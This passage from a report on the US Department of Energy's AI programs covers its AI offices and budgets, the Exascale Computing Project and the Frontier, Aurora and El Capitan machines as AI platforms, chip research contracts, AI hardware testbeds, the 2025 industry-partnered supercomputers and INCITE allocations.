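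- **Foundation models:** train open-source models in fields where DOE has data that others lack.
- **Self-driving laboratories:** explore building a laboratory for autonomous experiments, to generate new data.
- **Industry partnerships:** share data with leading AI companies and write research papers with them.

The office justified this plan with the example of the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that DOE helped fund. The collection began in 1971, and about 50 years later its data made possible AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The example is a good argument for shared data, which scientists at DOE's 2019 data roundtable had already requested. It also suggests that the benefits can take decades to appear.

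Ritankar Das, DOE's chief technology officer for AI, led the effort. Das had founded a company that built AI businesses for particular industries. The page lists three colleagues, including a former software engineer at Waymo, the self-driving car company, and a former DeepMind researcher. None of the four biographies mentions earlier work at a national laboratory. By contrast, laboratory managers wrote most of the agenda during the planning of 2019 to 2023.

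There is little sign that the lab got beyond planning. The page has no date, budget or deadlines, and lists no finished dataset, model or self-driving laboratory. Its contact address still includes the words "The Office of Placeholder". DOE's October 2025 compliance plan, which sets out who manages AI in the department, does not mention the revived office.

The Department of Energy kept the term "Super Intelligence." Its web page *What is Super Intelligence?* applies the term to systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, a definition close to that of AI in federal law. The page does not mention AITO or the Scientific Superintelligence Lab.

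### The Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum

On 20 November 2025, four days before the Genesis Mission order, DOE announced the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum as part of its wider reorganization. The office reports to Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. The press release did not explain what the office would do, and FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that it might take over some of CET's functions. The Department of Energy's *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025) shows that CET continued under a new name, the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps. In *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization Chart*, McDonald, Hantson and colleagues (2025) expected the new AI office to lead and coordinate DOE's development of AI and advanced supercomputers.

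The journalist Adrian Cho reported that many scientists feared DOE would create the office by taking pieces from the Office of Science. Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that basic quantum research would stay where it was, and that the new office would help companies turn that research into working technology. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked for past and projected staff numbers for every office on the new chart to be sure that each would have enough people to do its job (Zhang 2025, *House Science Committee Questions DOE Science Chief About Agency Reorganization*).

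DOE described the office's role more fully in its budget request for fiscal year 2027. The office would be responsible for delivering the Genesis Mission, including coordinating investments and tracking results, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*. Most of the $1.2 billion request would pay for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge and the equipment and buildings they need. A headquarters AI office would, for the first time, have enough money to influence the laboratories' work.

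The money would come from the Office of Science, as scientists had feared. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a background paper for a June 2026 hearing, reports that DOE proposed to cut that office's budget from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. Biological and environmental research would take the deepest cut, losing more than half its funding. The House spending bill rejected the transfer, providing $8.53 billion for the Office of Science and nothing for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum.

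## The Exascale Computing Project and its machines as AI platforms

From 2016 to 2024, DOE spent about $1.8 billion on the Exascale Computing Project (ECP), which prepared scientific software for the department's first exascale supercomputers. The department bought the machines (Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan) separately. When DOE's planners argued in 2023 that the laboratories could compete in AI, these machines were their best evidence. But DOE had planned them primarily for simulation, and researchers had to do a lot of extra work to train large AI models on them.

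### What the project did

ECP was part of the Exascale Computing Initiative, which the Office of Science and the NNSA ran together. The initiative also paid for site preparation and the vendors' engineering work, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Overview of the ECP*. About 1,000 people worked on ECP, and 15 of the 17 national laboratories took part. The six core laboratories were Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia.

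The project had three parts:

- **Applications:** 24 teams adapted scientific programs to GPUs, on subjects such as nuclear reactors, earthquakes, wind farms and the power grid.
- **Software:** Other teams developed 70 shared products, including mathematical libraries, programming tools and graphics software.
- **Hardware and integration:** Staff got the programs running at the computing centers, and six companies received money for chip and system research through a program called PathForward.

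ECP required eleven of its applications to do at least 50 times as much scientific work in a given time as they had at the start. The project's director, Diachin (2024), told ASCAC in *DOE Exascale Computing Project* that nine met this target, with gains from 70 to 3,467 times. Outside experts checked the results. Some of the gains came from much faster hardware rather than from the work of ECP's programmers.

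AI was a small part of the Exascale Computing Project (ECP). Project slides from 2016 listed machine learning among the problems the new machines would have to solve, and one of ECP's six co-design centers, ExaLearn, worked on it. In the project's last months, managers added a $1.8 million extension for AI, about 0.1% of the total cost. Until March 2024, four teams used the money to try machine learning on Frontier for wind turbines, fusion control, reactor materials and clouds in climate models.

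### The three machines

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Lawrence Livermore |
| Start | Unveiled in 2022 | Open to researchers from January 2025 | Ranked first in November 2024 |
| Main chips | 37,632 AMD MI250X GPUs | 63,744 Intel Max GPUs | AMD MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU |
| Power | 24.6 megawatts | About 40 megawatts | 29.7 megawatts |
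| World rank, November 2026 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, with Intel as the main contractor for Aurora. The power figures for Frontier and El Capitan come from TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year. Aurora's figure is an estimate that excludes storage and cooling. It is based on the machine's 10,624 nodes, each of which draws about 3.8 kilowatts in normal use, according to *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025). The Exascale Computing Project (2016) had aimed for 20 to 30 megawatts per machine, a target that Frontier and El Capitan met but Aurora did not.

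These were the three fastest machines on the list until June 2026, when the Chinese system LineShine took first place. The November list from TOP500 (2026) has the same top ten. El Capitan is the fastest of DOE's three, but most AI researchers can't use it. The plan was to open it briefly for unclassified science and then move it to classified work on nuclear weapons.

### Why each machine has two speeds

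A computer stores a number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit one has only two or three. Simulations usually need 64 bits because each step starts from the result of the last one, so small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps until they spoil the answer.

AI training needs much less numerical precision. Each adjustment to a model's parameters is estimated from a small sample of the data, so it is already imprecise, and a little more rounding rarely matters. Developers still keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters, because many adjustments are so small that a 16-bit number would round them away. Using both formats is called *mixed precision*.

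Computers can process shorter numbers faster. A 16-bit number takes up a quarter as much memory as a 64-bit one, so it moves faster, and the circuits that multiply it are smaller, so a chip can hold more of them. Allen and colleagues measured a typical Aurora GPU at about 29 trillion operations a second with 64-bit numbers, 44 trillion with 32-bit numbers, 420 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 854 trillion with 8-bit integers, which developers sometimes use to run finished models.

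The TOP500 ranking uses a test called High Performance Linpack (HPL), which measures a computer's speed in 64-bit arithmetic. The computer solves *N* linear equations in *N* unknowns, which takes about ⅔*N*³ operations, and its score is that number divided by the running time. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid et al., 2026) describes a run with 28.8 million equations. The coefficients alone fill 6.6 petabytes, and solving the equations takes 1.6 × 10^22 operations. At Aurora's score of 1.012 × 10^18 operations a second, that takes about 4 hours and 20 minutes.

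A second test, HPL-MxP, allows mixed precision. The computer first finds a rough solution using mostly 16-bit arithmetic. It then calculates in 64 bits how far the solution is from satisfying the equations, corrects it, and repeats this until the answer is as accurate as in the ordinary test. Aurora solved 57.7 million equations this way, twice as many as in the ordinary test. Doubling the number of equations requires eight times as much arithmetic, but Aurora's score implies that the run took only about three hours.

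TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives both scores for each machine, in exaflops (10^18 operations a second):

| Machine | HPL | HPL-MxP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

The machines rank differently in 64-bit arithmetic and mixed precision. LineShine, which has no GPUs, is first in 64-bit arithmetic but fourth in mixed precision. Aurora is well behind Frontier in 64-bit arithmetic but slightly ahead in mixed precision. A comparison between a DOE machine and a company's AI cluster therefore has to use the same precision for both. Companies usually quote 16-bit or 8-bit speeds, which are many times higher than the same machine's 64-bit TOP500 score.

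HPL-MxP still overstates how fast a machine can train AI models. The benchmark works on one enormous, regular table of numbers, while training also involves reading data, saving progress and constantly exchanging results between GPUs. Frontier's score works out to roughly 150 trillion operations a second for each of the two processors in an MI250X, which software treats as separate GPUs. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) reports between 61 and 74 trillion per processor when training language models on the machine.

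### Memory and the network

Dash and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge, wanted to know whether Frontier could train a model with a trillion parameters. Memory was the first obstacle. Training needs at least 14 bytes per parameter: six for two copies of the parameter, four for the latest adjustment and four for a running average of past adjustments. A trillion parameters therefore need at least 14 terabytes. Each half of a Frontier GPU has 64 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model has to be split across at least 219 halves.

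The researchers divided the model's layers into 64 consecutive groups and split the calculations inside each layer among eight GPU halves, so one copy of the model occupied 512 GPU halves. To go faster, they ran several copies on different data and combined the results.

This splitting creates traffic, and Frontier's connections vary in speed. The two halves of a GPU exchange 200 gigabytes a second, and separate GPUs in a node exchange 100. The link from a node to the rest of the machine also carries 100 gigabytes a second, but all eight halves share it, according to *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024). The study describes this network as limited compared with those of machines built for AI, such as Nvidia's Selene. Dash and colleagues therefore kept each layer inside a single node, where its constant exchanges were fastest.

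With these choices, the trillion-parameter model ran at 32% of the chips' maximum 16-bit speed, and a 22-billion-parameter model ran at 38%. The larger run used 3,072 GPU halves, about 4% of Frontier, and lost almost no efficiency as the team added more copies of the model. The team was measuring speed and stopped after ten training steps, so the experiment doesn't show that Frontier could finish training such a model.

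Using all of Frontier would raise another problem. Training ran much faster when each GPU half had at least one text sample to process at each step. Frontier has 75,264 GPU halves, but the largest batch the researchers knew of for training an open-source language model was about 8,000 samples. With much bigger batches, training can become unstable and the model may stop improving, so adding more chips is not enough to train a single model faster.

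Other programmers made up for some of the network's weakness by keeping more of the traffic inside each node. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) tested ways to do this on models with 10 and 20 billion parameters. An existing method from outside the laboratories raised the speed per GPU by up to 40.5%, and a version adapted to Frontier's layout added another 70.7%. Gains that large suggest standard AI software had been using the machine poorly.

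### Moving AI software from Nvidia to AMD and Intel

Most software for training large models is designed for Nvidia GPUs. Developers write its fastest parts in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. CUDA code does not run on Frontier's AMD GPUs, so Frontier's users had to adapt the software before they could train large models.

Dash and colleagues chose Megatron-DeepSpeed, a training package that Microsoft built on Nvidia's code. An automatic tool translated the CUDA parts into HIP, a similar language for AMD chips. The package normally compiles some of its components while it runs, which failed on AMD's software, so the team compiled them in advance. AMD's developers helped the team obtain a version of an Nvidia library for mixed-precision arithmetic. The team also adapted FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate how the tokens in a text relate to one another, to run on Frontier, which sped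 up training by as much as 30%.

Aurora was one of the first large installations of Intel GPUs, which were newer and less familiar to users. Intel adapted PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most widely used AI toolkits, for these chips and wrote a library that handles communication between GPUs. Researchers who wrote ordinary PyTorch programs could therefore avoid much of the low-level work.

Argonne's team for AuroraGPT, a language model for science, changed the sizes of the inner layers in Meta's Llama 3 design to suit the hardware, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT*. The team also fixed the software so that indexing the two trillion tokens of training data took two minutes instead of about an hour.

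The best evidence that Aurora trains models correctly is *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026). In it, Intel engineers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on four trillion tokens, closely following the recipe and data of OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Intel's model averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests and OLMoE 68.5%, a small gap given that OLMoE had gone through the data 1.3 times and Intel's model once. The engineers also wrote their own code for some of the main calculations, which made training 1.71 times as fast. They then spread a model with 220 billion parameters over 1,024 nodes, about a tenth of Aurora, and each node did about 90% as much work as when the model ran on 32 nodes.

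These are good results, but Intel has an interest in showing that its chips work. The results also came more than a year after Aurora opened. For the AI programs in Aurora's acceptance targets, the goal was at least 50 times the performance of an earlier DOE supercomputer. Aurora reached 70 times on BERT, an early language model, but only 42 times on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition program.

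### Failures, storage and queues

Training a large model uses thousands of chips together for weeks, and one broken chip can stop the whole run. Big simulations have the same weakness, so the laboratories knew the problem well. In 2016, ECP's planners hoped for an average of no more than one fault a week. Allen and colleagues say that failures on Aurora are about as common as in recent large AI clusters. Software on Aurora diagnoses faulty parts and repairs some of them without human help. Before each job, the system also runs a few randomly chosen tests for chips that give wrong answers without reporting an error.

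Goto and colleagues found that a brief fault in a single network connection could also hold up a whole group of processes, because each had to wait for the others. They rewrote the most sensitive step so that processes exchanged data directly in pairs, which reduced the effect of these stalls.

Vooturi and colleagues reserved spare nodes for such failures when they trained their models, and their software automatically replaced a broken node and restarted the run. Some faulty nodes kept running but produced invalid numbers that could have ruined the entire model, so the software checked every processor's results. It also kept two saved copies of the training run and overwrote the older one at each save, so that a failure during saving would leave the newer copy intact.

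Aurora's storage is one of its strengths for AI. Its main system can in theory deliver 31 terabytes a second, nearly 50 times as much as the conventional file system attached to the machine. But speed alone doesn't help when thousands of processes request the same file at once. Starting PyTorch on many nodes could overload the file system and leave much of the machine idle. Argonne now uses a program called Copper, which cuts loading times by up to 90% by letting nodes pass files to one another. Intel's engineers had a similar problem when every copy of a model loaded its parameters at the same time, and they solved it by reading the file once and sending the contents over the network.

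The laboratories also share their machines in a way that is awkward for AI. Aurora alone began supporting more than 70 projects in 2025, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*. A user requests a number of nodes for a limited time and waits in a queue until the nodes are free. This works well for a simulation that finishes in a day, but a training run that needs weeks has to save its state, stop and wait for another turn.

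### Aurora's late arrival

The Exascale Computing Project promised exascale computing by 2021 in an early fact sheet. Frontier came a year late, and Aurora much later. Workers finished installing Aurora in June 2023, but its first HPL benchmark run that November used only 5,439 of its 10,624 nodes and reached 0.585 exaflops. In May 2024 Aurora passed one exaflop using 87% of its nodes. Intel blamed hardware and cooling failures, operating errors and an unstable network for the missing nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer*. Argonne opened Aurora to general users on 27 January 2025.

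The delay hurt ECP first. Its teams used about 10.1 million node-hours on Frontier through the end of 2023, but only 411,000 on Aurora. Because access to the exascale machines came late, managers extended the project twice, by three months each time, at a total cost of $58 million. Diachin blamed the late access partly on the pandemic.

The timing was worse for AI. In its 2023 planning report, DOE expected to have the full capacity of both Frontier and Aurora by late that year. Aurora did not open to researchers until January 2025, 26 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Argonne and Intel had expected each of Aurora's GPUs to outperform Nvidia's A100, and tests on early applications suggested that they did. But the A100 dates from 2020, and AI companies were using faster chips by the time Aurora was ready.

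### How much carried over to AI

The Exascale Computing Project's *Foundations to National Progress* presents the project (ECP) as bringing together advances in simulation, data analysis and AI. But AI became a common use of the exascale machines mostly after ECP's applications had taken shape. Allen and colleagues list the programming methods behind 15 ECP applications prepared for Aurora, and only one, a cancer project called CANDLE, relied on AI toolkits. Of the 34 projects that won time on Aurora in 2025 through INCITE, DOE's largest competition for outside researchers, ten relied on them.

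Much of what ECP left behind was useful for AI. More than 1,000 researchers learned to program GPUs. Laboratory staff got used to working with vendors' engineers to track down faults in new chips. Oak Ridge used the same approach to get Nvidia's AI software to run on AMD hardware. The wider exascale initiative paid for sites that can power and cool machines of 25 megawatts or more, and the sites will outlast the computers in them.

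ECP's software carried over to AI less well than its machines did. ECP's teams built excellent tools for solving the equations of physics, but people training language models mainly needed PyTorch, Megatron and DeepSpeed, which all came from companies. Oak Ridge's computing center paid for Dash and colleagues' work, and Intel's engineers built their own training software for Aurora.

DOE also failed to keep some of the expertise. Diachin told ASCAC that key people had left because there was no coordinated plan for what would follow ECP. Only about half of the application teams kept at least half of their ECP funding. ECP had also absorbed existing research programs and turned them toward short-term goals at the expense of long-term ones. The timing was unfortunate because AI was changing quickly in those years.

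The exascale work helped most where scientists combined AI with simulation. One of the four teams in ECP's small AI extension studied materials for the inner wall of the ITER fusion reactor. The team used quantum calculations to train models of the forces between atoms in tungsten alloys. This took a day on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Berkeley, with no human intervention, whereas developing such a model had previously taken weeks. The team also used such models in simulations on Frontier that took the equivalent of four days on the whole machine. The simulations showed that helium from the fusion reaction would make one candidate material porous and cancel out the benefit of adding zirconium carbide to the tungsten.

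## Chip partnerships and AI hardware testbeds

DOE began paying AMD and Intel for research in 2012, about a decade before their chips went into Frontier and Aurora. Its laboratories later set up testbeds where researchers could try start-ups' AI chips on scientific problems before anyone bought them in large numbers. In 2025 DOE began making deals in which companies help pay for a supercomputer and use part of it.

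### Research contracts before a purchase

Chip companies spend years designing a new processor and settle its main features before customers can order it. DOE wanted to influence designs earlier because its simulations need fast 64-bit arithmetic and networks that join thousands of nodes, which few other customers would pay for. In co-design, DOE pays part of a company's research costs years before choosing a supplier. The company pays the rest and can use the results in products for other customers.

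The laboratories contribute test cases. Their full simulation codes are long, and some are secret, so scientists write short programs called proxy applications that imitate the most demanding calculations. LULESH, from Livermore, imitates a blast wave simulation. Engineers can run such a program on a software model of a planned chip, see where the processor waits for data, and change the design. The scientists also learn early how they will have to rewrite their own codes.

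DOE paid for four rounds of this research:

| Program | Announced | DOE funding | Companies | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward | August 2012 | $62.5 million | AMD, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Whamcloud | Processors, memory, storage |
| DesignForward | November 2013 | $25.4 million | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Networks between nodes |
| FastForward 2 | November 2014 | $99.2 million | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Nodes, memory |
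| PathForward | June 2017 | $258 million | AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Memory, networks, reliability, energy use |

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Fast Forward* gives the sums for both FastForward rounds, and Bashor's *DOE Awards $25.4 Million in Contracts for Exascale Supercomputer Interconnect Design* (2013) gives the sum for DesignForward. Together, the four rounds cost DOE about $445 million.

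Staff from DOE and seven laboratories evaluated the FastForward proposals. Intel won the largest award of the first round, $19.0 million, and then bought Whamcloud, a storage company that had won another $8.0 million. AMD and Nvidia received a little over $12 million each, and IBM received $10.5 million.

PathForward had the clearest cost-sharing rule. The companies had to pay at least 40% of the research costs, which brought the total to at least $430 million over three years, according to *DOE Shells Out $258 Million to Six Vendors to Develop Exascale Hardware* (Feldman, 2017).

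Research contracts were separate from orders for machines. In November 2014, the Department of Energy announced FastForward 2 together with the purchase of new supercomputers. Burt (2014) reported in *IBM, Nvidia Get $325 Million to Build 2 Supercomputers* that IBM, Nvidia and the network company Mellanox got $325 million to build two of them. Through FastForward 2, DOE was supporting AMD, Cray and Intel as possible future suppliers while it bought from their competitors. The strategy worked, as HPE, which acquired Cray in 2019, built all three exascale machines with AMD or Intel chips. But Aurora, the Intel machine, was years late even though Intel had received the most research money in the first round.

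### Did the research help produce AI chips?

In 2024, DOE claimed that its work with chip companies had helped develop components of the chips behind leading AI models. The claim is plausible for AMD but much weaker for Nvidia, whose chips trained most of those models.

AMD's case is the easiest to trace. Its FastForward 2 awards, worth more than $32 million, paid for research on future memory and on chips that combine a CPU with a GPU, according to Guru3D's *AMD awarded $32 million for extreme scale high performance computing research*. El Capitan runs on one of these combined chips, the MI300A. Large technology companies run language models on the MI300X, a closely related AMD chip without the CPU. This is good evidence that DOE supported the right research at the right company, although it doesn't prove that AMD would have dropped the idea without the money.

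PathForward's research topics also matched what AI companies would soon need, though they were broad topics that every chip company was working on. The Exascale Computing Project's *On the Path to the Nation’s First Exascale Supercomputers* lists new kinds of memory, faster connections, better reliability and lower energy use. In the project's *PathForward Vendors Weigh In on Funding Announcement*, Intel's chief exascale architect, Al Gara, predicted in 2017 that the gains would reach AI as well as simulation. The public descriptions of the contracts don't connect specific research results to parts of an AI chip.

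Nvidia received $12.4 million in the first FastForward round, when it was spending more than $1 billion a year on research. The round began in 2012, the same year that researchers at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom. Demand from AI developers soon gave Nvidia a much stronger reason than any research contract to improve its chips for AI. Google designed its own AI processors, called TPUs, and had no contract in any of the four programs.

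DOE may have had more influence on Nvidia as a customer. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) describes Summit, its 2018 machine, as the first supercomputer with high-bandwidth memory and NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Both are now standard in AI data centers. Nvidia was already selling a chip with both in 2016, so the technology did not depend on Summit. But DOE had ordered the machine in 2014, and a large sale agreed that far ahead would have made Nvidia's investment less risky.

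### The testbeds

By the late 2010s, start-ups were designing chips specifically for neural networks. The chips' advertised speeds were hard to compare, and nobody knew how well they would handle scientific data. A testbed lets a laboratory find out by buying or borrowing one or two systems, which is far less risky than building a supercomputer around untested chips.

Argonne became the first announced customer for a Cerebras system in 2019. The lab's AI Testbed grew to include machines from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore, Groq and Intel-owned Habana. In 2022 Argonne began opening the testbed to outside researchers.

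Livermore, by contrast, attached its testbed machines to existing supercomputers. In 2020 it connected a Cerebras system to Lassen and a SambaNova system to a smaller cluster called Corona. It wanted to run a physics simulation on the main machine while the AI chip ran a surrogate model for part of the calculation. This only works if data can move between them quickly.

Sandia set up a Cerebras testbed called Kingfisher in 2024. That December, Cerebras announced that it and Sandia had trained a trillion-parameter model on a single system. The run was a demonstration of scale and did not produce a finished model. Frontier's users have to split a model that big across many GPUs, whereas the Cerebras system keeps the parameters in a large external memory unit and sends them to the chip one layer at a time. Sandia also tests chips loosely modeled on the brain, including those in Intel's Hala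 Point system, which has 1.15 billion artificial neurons.

Cerebras and SambaNova both designed their chips to address a weakness in GPUs, which in many programs spend more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic. A GPU keeps most of its data in memory chips beside the processor. For each operation, it typically fetches numbers from that memory, calculates, and writes the results back.

**Cerebras** makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, a dinner-plate-sized disc that other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. The second version has 850,000 small processors, or cores, and 40 gigabytes of memory spread among them. Each core has about 48 kilobytes beside it and direct links to its four neighbors, so data travels a very short distance. But 40 gigabytes is less than the memory of half a Frontier GPU, so bigger problems need outside storage or don't fit at all.

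**SambaNova** chips contain a grid of computing and memory units that software can connect in different ways. Before a model runs, a compiler assigns each of its operations to a different area of the chip. Data flows from one area to the next, so most intermediate results never go back to memory outside the chip. This works best when the operations are known in advance and stay the same for a long time, as in a neural network.

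### A test against Frontier

The most impressive result from these chips was a simulation of how atoms move in metals, not an AI application. *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (Santos, Moore, Oppelstrup and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation, which a team from Cerebras and all three weapons laboratories ran on a Cerebras chip.

Molecular dynamics programs calculate the force on every atom, move each one a tiny distance, and repeat. A step typically covers one or two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), while the slow changes that weaken a metal can take microseconds or much longer. The steps must run in order, so a bigger computer can simulate more atoms but can't easily simulate a longer period. When each GPU has few atoms, most of each step goes to starting calculations and exchanging messages.

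The researchers gave each atom its own core. In every step, a core:

1. sends its atom's position to nearby cores and receives theirs
2. picks out the atoms close enough to matter
3. calculates the force using the embedded atom method, a standard approximation for metals
4. moves its atom.

As atoms drift, neighboring cores swap them so that atoms close together in the metal stay close together on the chip.

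The chip simulated about 800,000 tantalum atoms at more than 270,000 steps a second. This was 179 times the best rate the team measured on Frontier, which ran about 1,500 steps a second using a standard program called LAMMPS. For copper and tungsten, the chip was roughly 100 times faster than Frontier. At two femtoseconds a step, the chip could simulate about 47 microseconds of tantalum a day, compared with about a quarter of a microsecond on Frontier. It also used much less energy per step.

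The comparison favors Cerebras. A problem with 800,000 atoms is tiny for Frontier, which can simulate billions, and the chip can't handle much more than one atom per core. The embedded atom method is also fairly simple. More accurate force models, such as the machine-learned ones that ECP's fusion team used for tungsten, need more arithmetic and memory per atom. The chip calculates in 32 bits at most, and it needed a new program. Still, adding GPUs could not have closed a gap this large on the same problem, so the result is a real scientific gain for people who need long simulations of small samples.

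### What became of the test systems

Argonne and Sandia kept using Cerebras hardware and moved to its third-generation systems. Argonne used newer SambaNova machines for inference in a service that gives researchers access to language models. Inference suits these designs because the model stays fixed while new data passes through it.

Some of the other suppliers lost their independence. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, bought Graphcore in 2024, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder in December 2025. A laboratory that had built a large machine around Graphcore's or Groq's chips would have faced an uncertain future, which is a good argument for testing on a small scale first.

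The big machines DOE announced in 2025 all use AMD or Nvidia chips, and none of the testbed companies supplied their main chips. Software is a likely reason, since researchers had only just finished moving their codes to GPUs and would have had to move them again to use the testbed companies' chips. The testbeds gave laboratories useful specialist machines but had little visible effect on DOE's largest purchases.

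### The machines announced in 2025

DOE announced Doudna, a supercomputer for Berkeley, in May 2025. In October, it announced Solstice and Equinox at Argonne and Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge within two days of each other.

| Machine | Partners | Main chips | Promised date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doudna | Dell, Nvidia | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2026 | Small early system delivered by March 2026 |
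| Lux | AMD, HPE, at first Oracle | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | Early 2026 | Open since November 2026 |
| Discovery | AMD, HPE | AMD MI430 | Delivery in 2028 | Planned to start work in 2029 |
| Equinox | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | First half of 2026 | In planning in mid-2026 |
| Solstice | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | None given | In planning in mid-2026 |

Doudna is closest to an ordinary purchase. Dell and Nvidia are building it under contract, and it should perform more than ten times as well as Perlmutter, Berkeley's current machine, according to MeriTalk's *DoE, Dell, NVIDIA to Build NERSC's Next-Gen Supercomputer*. It must serve 11,000 users (Berkeley Lab, *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA*, 2025). Staff first received Cech, a system with 144 GPUs from Nvidia's previous generation, to rehearse delivery, installation and software setup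 (Berkeley Lab, 2026).

Lux is the first working example of the new model. A department official said in TribLive's report that DOE hosts the computer, the companies provide the machine and the capital, and both sides share the computing power. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Reuters figure of $1 billion in public and private money for Lux and Discovery together. How much each side pays is not public.

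The terms for using Lux are much clearer. OLCF runs the machine for DOE and allocates 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half go to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users, including AMD, which develops and tests its products on Lux and can bring in other customers. A paying partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, enough to keep about 40 nodes running continuously. The paid half has room for at most ten such purchases a year, and fewer if AMD uses any of that time itself. Paying customers can keep their results private, and their projects can last up to five years.

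AMD built Lux mainly for AI. It can reach up to 20 exaflops when training with 8-bit numbers, but it reached only 0.22 exaflops on the 64-bit TOP500 test in November 2026, when it entered the list in 14th place. Frontier is six times faster on that test. Discovery should be better balanced, because its chip is a version of AMD's AI processor with features from traditional supercomputing, and AMD promises full 64-bit precision. This suggests that scientific customers can still influence chip design, even though AI companies buy far more chips than DOE does.

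Under Argonne's three-phase deal, Oracle was to give DOE researchers immediate access to NVIDIA chips in its own data centers, followed by Equinox and then Solstice, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). Work on Equinox was to start right away, and NVIDIA (2025) expected the system to be available in the first half of 2026. In May 2026, gentic news reported in *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science* that Equinox was "now being stood up" and that Solstice would use newer Vera Rubin chips. But in June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both as "in the planning stages". Argonne is the better authority on its own systems, so Equinox almost certainly missed its date.

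### Competition, control and speed

DOE's main argument for the new model is speed. It said that "shared investments and shared computing power" let it bring supercomputers online faster, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called this a "commonsense approach". Lux only partly supports the claim. The Department of Energy (2025) promised it for early 2026, but StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reported that it was still under construction that July. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live on 20 November, almost 13 months after the announcement. That is late but still very fast by DOE's standards. Much of the speed came from using a chip that AMD was already selling, whereas Discovery has to wait for a new one. DOE could also have saved time by buying existing chips with its own money.

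Competition is a more serious concern. Laboratory reviewers compared proposals from several companies for the FastForward contracts, and Oak Ridge published a request for proposals for Discovery in 2024. When DOE announced Solstice and Equinox, it named Nvidia and Oracle without explaining how it had chosen them or whether other companies could have made offers. A company willing to pay for part of a machine has an advantage over one with a better design and less cash, and the start-ups from the testbeds could hardly finance 100,000 chips. DOE rightly says that such partnerships have a long history in supercomputing, but in the earlier programs it paid rival companies at the same time, which kept several suppliers competing.

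The terms can also change without much public explanation. OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) described Oracle's cloud as part of Lux. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing commentator, noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. He believes AMD buys its time on Lux roughly at cost. If so, AMD gets a large test machine, with a national laboratory's staff and power supply, without paying a commercial markup. DOE gets half of a machine it did not have to finance alone. Whether this is a good deal for the public depends on AMD's contribution.

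There is less reason to worry about who controls Lux day to day, because Oak Ridge operates it under the same level of security controls as Frontier and half of its computing time is reserved for the Genesis Mission. Solstice is harder to judge. Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for it, where it would go and what research it was for. Argonne has since said that Solstice will be on its campus and support the Genesis Mission, but neither DOE nor the companies have published how they will divide the costs or computing time.

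## How researchers get time on the machines

Scientists from outside the laboratories can use Frontier and Aurora for free, but they have to compete for time. The largest share, up to 60%, goes through the INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) program. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) has about 30%, and the directors of the two computing centers allocate the other 10%. At Berkeley's center, DOE program managers control most of the computing time.

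### How INCITE works

Almost any researcher may apply. Under the program's policy (INCITE, 2024), applicants can come from universities, companies or government laboratories anywhere in the world, whoever funds their research, and they don't need a partner in the United States. The subject matter is more restricted. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026) told applicants in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* that the machines may not hold classified information, information about developing weapons of mass destruction, or data that identifies individuals. DOE also has to approve every project.

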